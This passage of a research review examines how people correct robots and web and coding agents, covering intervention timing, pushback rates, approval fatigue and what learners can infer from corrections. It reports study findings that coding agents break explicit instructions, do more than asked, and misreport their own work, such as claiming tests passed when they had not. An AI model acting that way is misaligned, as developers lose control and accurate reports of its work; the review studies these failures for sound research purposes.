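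In tunnel 3, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until it took the wrong tunnel near the end of the mission, and only a few people noticed and corrected that mistake. Many of the other interventions were probably unnecessary. Holding back from intervening would not have been enough to catch the wrong turn, though, because the robot kept moving and gave no obvious sign of a problem.

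### Confidence and requests for help

Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants. On a ten-point scale, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced participants 6.8, while intermediates averaged 4.2, significantly lower than both other groups. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question, but the pattern suggests that a learning system shouldn't give more weight to corrections from more confident people. A system that did would give novices' corrections about as much weight as experienced participants' and give intermediates' corrections the least, even though the robot covered more ground with intermediates' help than with novices'.

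All but two of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and those two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to ask rather than leave them to decide when to help (16 or 17 of the 27, based on the published test statistic). Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as stronger among novices, but expertise had no significant effect on it.

A robot that asks for help would reduce missed corrections, at least for failures it can detect. This ability would have been little use in tunnel 3, where the robot didn't recognise its mistake. Requests would also change what a learner can infer from the timing of corrections, since that timing would depend partly on when the robot asked.

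### Experience with robots, tasks and teaching

The intermediates waited like the experienced participants but often pointed the robot in the wrong direction, as novices did, which suggests that expertise isn't a single scale. General experience with robots may be enough to make people patient, while choosing a good waypoint may take experience with the particular robot and its surroundings. This reading is tentative because the experienced group had only five people, who differed from the others in several ways at once.

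Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013), in *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*, studied skill at controlling robots directly. Operators managed a team of robots that had to move objects without dropping them, and the system adjusted the robots' autonomy to suit each operator's skill. According to Jiang and colleagues, novices in that study gave more stop commands, while experts controlled the robots more decisively. Jiang and colleagues see the same caution in their own novices.

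The similarity may be superficial. An operator driving a robot may say or press "stop" for reasons unrelated to a fault. *Making Sense of Stop*, an analysis of conversations between people and robots, distinguishes between "stop" as an instruction about where to halt and "stop" as a sign that the robot has misunderstood something. A novice who gives many stop commands may be parking carefully rather than reacting early to failures.

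Lewis and Sukthankar later found in *Know Thy User* (2014) that the interface that worked best for users depended mainly on their relative expertise. Researchers can measure expertise directly, for example with separate tests of driving, handling objects and coordinating several robots, which would be more informative than asking people how experienced they are. Participants in the tunnel study took a quiz meant to assess their expertise, but the researchers say they based the groups on the survey.

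Short training can also make people look less capable than they are. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) points out that researchers often choose the length of training arbitrarily, so participants are still learning during the experiment and their results vary widely. In the tunnel study, everyone had a practice session, but the experienced participants had also used the simulator for at least a year. Some of the difference in waypoint placement could therefore come from skill with the controls.

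An experienced operator may know how to free a stuck robot without knowing which examples would help it learn to free itself. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, note that earlier work had not shown that people could teach long tasks well in a new setting without first being taught a strategy. The tunnel robot didn't learn from its waypoints, so the tunnel study can't show who would have taught it best.

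Studies of robot arms rarely compare novices with experts. Smith and colleagues recruited 15 people for their study of shared control and then removed the only one who reported the highest level of robotics experience. The first study by Teegavarapu and colleagues included no novices. Ai and colleagues included three operators with different amounts of experience, and 40 to 55 percent of each operator's attempts over three rounds needed no takeover. Three people are too few to separate the effect of experience from other differences between them.

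Teegavarapu and colleagues also used simulated supervisors of varying skill to test how the quality of corrections affects learning. When the supervisor always succeeded at the task, methods that copy corrections, such as HG-DAgger, were competitive. With less skilled supervisors, Q-OIL did best because it treats corrections only as suggestions. The experiment shows why a learner might treat novices' actions differently from experts', but it doesn't show whether novices would step in earlier.

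### Misreading a novice's early correction

A supervisor may step in early because they dislike delays or because they don't expect the robot to recover. A learning algorithm that applies an expert's intervention threshold to a novice can mistake one reason for the other.

Suppose a robot stalls on a slope. If it is really stuck, it will lose ten minutes unless someone steps in. An experienced supervisor and a novice both find stepping in about as bothersome as a one-minute delay. The experienced supervisor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the robot is stuck, so the expected delay from waiting is half a minute, and they wait. The novice thinks the chance is 50 percent, which makes the expected delay five minutes, so they step in.

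Both supervisors want the same thing. But if the learner assumes the novice also knows the chance is 5 percent, it must conclude from the intervention that delays bother the novice at least twice as much. The robot might then take a long way round to avoid slopes it could climb.

The harm done when a novice steps in early depends on the algorithm. EIL and RLIF would both penalise what the robot did just before the intervention, even if it was acceptable. HG-DAgger would be less affected by early timing but more affected by a badly aimed correction.

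Wang and colleagues' method, which uses timing to infer a person's goal, could also infer the wrong goal if it learned from experienced supervisors and was then used with novices. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model could represent the difference between the two groups, but the learner would have to estimate separately how well each group expects the robot to do.

The meaning of a supervisor's silence also depends on their experience. If a novice steps in at the first obvious halt, their silence is evidence that the robot hasn't visibly stalled. An experienced supervisor may stay silent through a long stall, so a robot that treats their silence as approval could learn that stalling is fine. A robot that assumes novices wait as long as experts would learn too little from a novice's silence.

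One solution is to estimate each person's threshold, much as MIND MELD estimates how each person steers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could infer expertise from behaviour during the task. Milliken and Hollinger describe a system that does this by raising the estimated probability that a user is an expert as the user takes more actions typical of experts.

Timing alone would be a poor guide to whether a person is a novice or more experienced. With a difference of 70 seconds between groups and a standard deviation of 110 seconds, the best simple cut-off would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Averaging the timing of four interventions would raise this to about 74 percent if the interventions were independent and the robot had data on the typical timing for each tunnel.

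The robot could instead tell people how likely it is to recover. This might not be enough for novices, since Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices ignored a robot's statements about its confidence. Letting novices watch several recoveries before they start might work better. An experiment could show half of them recordings of recoveries and the other half recordings of smooth driving, then compare when the two groups step in. If watching recoveries makes novices wait longer, their early corrections come at least partly from what they expect of the robot, not entirely from a stronger dislike of delay.

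## Correcting web and coding agents in real use

People who supervise a software agent read a record of its actions, often after it has finished. They can't feel it going wrong, as they could with a robot arm. A web agent works in a browser, clicking, typing and scrolling to do tasks such as finding a flight. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, each message from a person set off about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

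People can correct these agents by sending a message once the agent has finished, interrupting it while it works, taking over a step themselves, or undoing what it did. For example, a coding agent might edit ten files, the third of which is a settings file it shouldn't have changed. A minute later, the developer reads the changes and tells it to leave the settings file alone. That message identifies the mistake and tells the agent what to avoid in future, which a push can't do. But a method like RLIF, which penalises the step just before an intervention, would penalise the tenth edit instead of the third. The one-line rule couldn't use the message, because it needs a corrected path to compare with the original. The person's effort is also less informative to a learner, since asking for a large change may take no more typing than asking for a small one.

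### Four ways of sharing a web task

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to do 20 tasks each with a web agent called CowPilot. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. They could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back.

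On the assigned tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person took 1.6. On the tasks people chose, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper's introduction gives 1,476, which would be about one step in three. The averages fit the paper's other figures better, so people probably took about one step in six.

The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took relative to the agent, how late those steps came, and how often the agent acted again afterwards. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

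| Pattern | How often people stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Usually late | They tended to keep control, often to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They regularly swapped control with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent did most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently handed control back |

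The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, so that number isn't a finding about people, and the groups average only five people. Two of the measures also overlap. An intervention counts as handing back control only if the agent takes at least one more step, so someone who steps in to make the last click can't hand it back. In tasks of seven to nine steps, that could make a person who likes to finish tasks themselves look unwilling to share control.

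Even so, the differences between the groups matter for a learning algorithm. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of their data for predicting interventions because it contained no interventions. An algorithm that treats silence as approval would count every step those people watched as approved, even if they would have let almost anything pass.

### Stepping in when the agent has done nothing wrong

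Participants often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, repeating an action that hadn't worked, or picking a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Others stepped in because they disliked a choice the agent had made. Some hadn't thought to specify a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one, so their correction added a preference that wasn't in their instructions.

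People sometimes intervened without objecting to anything the agent had chosen. Some took over to get past a captcha, a difficult drop-down menu or a page that had failed to load properly. The agent had reached the right place but couldn't operate what it found there. Others took control in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

The same is true of coding agents. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The most common were:

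| Why the person interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 14 percent of interruptions therefore came from people who either already had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves. RLIF would give all of these interruptions the same penalty, and could teach an agent to avoid behaviour that had just helped someone. What the person does next could help show why they interrupted. For example, someone who solves a captcha and immediately hands back control has probably not rejected the agent's plan.

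### Predicting interventions on the web

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the person would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, 37 of which were interventions. The table shows some of their published scores converted into counts.

| Predictor | Interventions caught, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 other steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
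| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |

The researchers report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points (they write "percent"). Most of Gemma's gain came from no longer predicting an intervention at nearly every step. The trained model is only as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. It did learn something, though, because half of the interventions it predicted were correct, compared with about 15 percent for predictions made at random moments. The other three models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers had them answer without reasoning first, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

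Guo and colleagues also trained a separate, smaller model for each group that intervened. Each group's own model generally predicted its interventions best, which suggests that the groups differ in when they step in as well as how often. The exception was the takeover group, for which the hands-on users' model did better. The takeover group's model had only 11 interventions to train on.

The researchers then built an agent called PlowPilot, which asks for input only when the model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, including four of the original participants, and their ratings averaged 36.8 percent higher than the earlier agent's. PlowPilot used the same underlying agent but presumably asked for input less often, and people may have liked that regardless of the timing. Comparing it with an agent that asks just as rarely, but at random moments, would show whether the predictions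 helped.

### How often developers push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their work publicly. The dataset, first released in April 2026, had grown by September to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 messages from 589 people. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code.

A language model read each message that wasn't an interruption, along with the conversation before it, and decided whether the developer was pushing back. It distinguished three kinds of pushback:

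- **Correction**, in a narrower sense than elsewhere: the developer supplies missing information or changes the agent's direction.
- **Rejection**: the developer refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead.
- **Failure report**: the developer says that the result doesn't work.

Baumann and colleagues report that developers in the Claude Code sessions pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns, counting three kinds of pushback together, and interrupted in another 4.5 percent. Developers pushed back after the agent had finished about ten times as often as they stopped it midway. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so many turns probably ended before anyone could have spotted a fault.

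Developers pushed back in half of all turns, but the agent didn't necessarily make a mistake each time. The pushback categories include developers changing their minds, even when the agent did exactly what they had asked. Another language model rated 87.5 percent of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so pushback seems to be a normal part of sessions that go fairly well.

The language model's labels are also unreliable. Two people labelled messages separately and agreed 94 percent of the time on whether a message was pushback. The model matched their final answers on 79 of 100 messages, and on only 67 when it also had to identify the kind of pushback. If it is wrong about 21 percent of all messages, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25 percent, if every mistake was a false alarm, or as high as 67 percent, if every mistake was a miss. Baumann and colleagues warn against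 taking these labels at face value.

The software logs interruptions, so they don't depend on this model. In 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan, although such actions make up only 0.1 percent of all actions. Many people evidently step in after reading a plan, before the agent changes any code. The log may also count declining a plan as an interruption. Either way, a written plan lets people correct a mistake before it happens, whereas most of the Yale participants waited until late in the robot's motion.

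Another model sorted sessions by the developer's style. The most common style was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections. On average, 74.5 percent of a developer's sessions fit their most frequent style, so developers are fairly consistent. However, the figure is 100 percent by definition for the 22 percent of developers with only one session. If the average includes them, the average for everyone else is only about 67 percent.

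### The same sessions, counted differently

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. SWE-chat supplied about 69 percent of the sessions with agents that run in a terminal, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about those agents. The sessions with agents built into code editors all came from SpecStory, so they provide separate evidence.

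Tang and colleagues used a language model to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass checked the evidence for each one and kept 16,118 episodes. An episode could involve more than one problem:

| What the agent did | All episodes | Agents in code editors | Agents in terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
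| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

When an agent breaks an explicit instruction, the developer often has to repeat it. The repetition shows that the agent didn't follow the objective, but adds little about what the objective is. A correction is more informative when the agent has misread a vague request, because it clarifies what the developer meant. A learner that treats both kinds of correction as new information about the person's wishes would infer too much from the repeated instruction.

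Developers often found problems by checking the agent's work. For instance, the agent would say that an upload or test had succeeded, and the developer would reply that it hadn't. Baumann and colleagues likewise conclude that people typically catch errors only when they inspect the output.

Only 9.3 percent of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0 percent. The last figure may understate how often agents fix their own mistakes, because the researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected, which left out errors that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

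Developers took over most often, in 13.3 percent of cases, when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to reverse. How people correct an agent may therefore depend on which correction is easiest, as well as on what went wrong.

The two studies report very different rates. In terminal sessions, Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per developer message, or about one in 20. They cite a pushback rate of 41 percent from the April release of SWE-chat, which supplied most of those sessions. Part of the gap arises because they count several complaints about one problem as a single episode, but that alone would explain the gap only if each episode averaged about eight complaints. They also required stronger evidence and counted only departures from what the developer had wanted, whereas SWE-chat's categories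 include changes of mind. An algorithm trained on SWE-chat's labels would receive corrections about eight times as often as one trained on Tang and colleagues' labels.

### Changes over time

Tang and colleagues found that episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, with a fitted trend that fell by about 0.12 episodes per message. Some of this fall may come from a shift from code editors, where the rate was 0.132, to terminals, where it was 0.051. But even a complete shift would explain only about two thirds of the fall.

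Broken instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, but the total was falling, so they didn't necessarily become more common. The growth in the share of inaccurate self-reports wasn't significant when the researchers analysed editors and terminals separately, so it may partly reflect the shift towards terminals.

By contrast, pushback and interruptions in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. People may have given better agents harder tasks or raised their standards, which would keep the number of corrections up. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having different agents do the same 109 tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat, with a simulated user. The simulated user kept to the original developer's wishes, so its standards couldn't rise the way a real person's might. Stronger agents generally needed fewer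 corrections.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a program that watches a coding agent and sends it hints when the agent seems to be going wrong. They turned it on for half of Meta's traffic for 15 days. Engineers couldn't see the hints, but they intervened significantly less often in sessions with the program. Both halves ran at the same time, so fatigue or changing standards can't easily explain the difference. The engineers probably intervened less because the agent needed less correcting.

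Problems also tended to persist from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 52 percent chance of containing another, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. A learner that treats corrections as independent would miss this pattern. Some projects may be harder or have stricter developers, so the pattern doesn't show that one correction causes the next.

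### What changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, but users can let it approve everything automatically. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people use this option more as they gain experience, and also interrupt more:

| Users | Sessions with full automatic approval | Turns the user interrupted |
|---|---|---|
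| New | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | About 5% (around 10 sessions) |
| Experienced | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. A new user can stop a bad command by declining it, whereas someone with automatic approval has to interrupt. Suppose a new user declines an action in 4 percent of turns and interrupts in 5 percent, while an experienced user only interrupts, in 9 percent. Both stop the agent equally often, but a learner that counts only interruptions would rate the experienced user as almost twice as critical.

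The comparison also mixes different kinds of people, because the most experienced users are unusually heavy users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so reaching 750 sessions would take about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more input. Tracking the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much individuals change.

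Experienced users of the tunnel robot waited longer than novices to step in, but that study measured when people intervened, not how often. The two results are compatible because someone can ignore small delays and still interrupt more often overall if they let the agent do more by itself.

Experience with a tool is also different from knowledge of the task. In Anthropic's study of expertise, Claude rated how well each person seemed to understand what they were working on. When a session ran into trouble, people rated as novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time, and everyone else did so 5 to 7 percent of the time. So novices may make few corrections because they give up rather than because they are satisfied.

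Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them, so the study can't show that experts make more corrections. People who quit early also have less chance to show what they know and may be rated less expert as a result, which could inflate the difference in abandonment.

### Approving without looking

People may approve an agent's actions without reading them, so an approval may not be much more informative than silence, even though the person has to do something to give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing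 trust.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than others, so awareness of the risks doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. The answers are self-reported, and the respondents aren't a representative sample of developers. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other suspicious responses.

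Some prompts also don't give people enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does. A person who approves the command hasn't judged the script's actions. A learner could give more weight to approvals when the person has first opened the relevant file, or has at least taken long enough to read the prompt.

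### Faults, repairs and sessions missing from the logs

Tang and colleagues can find only problems that a developer mentioned in the conversation, but other tools can find some of the faults that nobody noticed. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a program that looks for known security weaknesses, to scan the code that developers saved to their projects. Changes introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it.

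Developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, but that doesn't mean they supervised the agents equally well. They probably missed chances to correct many of the weaknesses in the agents' code, since they could have caught them before saving it. But two Semgrep rules produced almost half of the findings, and some developers may have considered those weaknesses acceptable.

The Meta study's data could also be used to look for missed corrections. Its classifiers checked about 42,900 agent runs, whether or not anyone had complained, and detected misbehaviour in about 29 percent. Comparing the flagged runs with what users wrote would give an estimate of how many problems users did not correct. The classifiers make mistakes too, so people would need to check a sample.

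Developers may also fix a fault by hand without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues exclude these silent repairs, and note that this makes small coding errors look rarer than they are, since developers can easily fix them in the editor. Baumann and colleagues can detect some of these repairs because their data link each session to the code the developer saved. About 59 percent of the lines that agents wrote survived, and developers discarded about 30 percent. In 92 of a sample of 100 such deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in any form.

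These edits could be more useful to a learner than messages, because the agent's version and the saved version provide the before and after that the one-line rule needs. However, a developer may delete working code because they no longer want the feature, and may keep code they never read. The researchers could also match code to sessions unambiguously in only 48 percent of cases.

SWE-chat doesn't include sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20 percent of all sessions were abandoned this way and deserved a score of zero, the true average success rating would be 58.6 out of 100 rather than 73.2. Novices abandon troubled sessions more often, so public logs probably under-represent novices and the corrections they tried before giving up.

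### Guessing what a message meant

Even when the log contains a correction, researchers usually rely on a language model to infer the reason. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. It recommends always letting the model answer that nothing notable happened.

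Tang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. Their second pass rejected 46 percent of the episodes the first had found. In some of these, the agent had done something the model flagged as inappropriate, but the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. People judged 93 percent of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. Causes were harder to identify. Two human experts agreed on the cause of an episode only 65 percent of the time, and the model couldn't determine a cause in 27 percent of episodes.

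Testing a model's labels on one set of conversations may also not show how well they work on another. Anthropic (2026) had outside researchers, who could not read the Claude conversations they were studying, first try their questions on a public dataset. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to real usage.

These mistakes matter because an agent may need to learn different things from similar messages. Suppose a developer tells an agent to use an older version of a library. If the developer asked for that version at the start, the agent should learn to follow instructions. If they have just realised that they prefer it, the agent should learn the preference and perhaps ask next time. If a colleague changed the plan a minute ago, the agent's original choice was right when it made it, so training should not penalise that choice. Asking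 the developer for the reason when they send the message would be more reliable than having a model guess it later.
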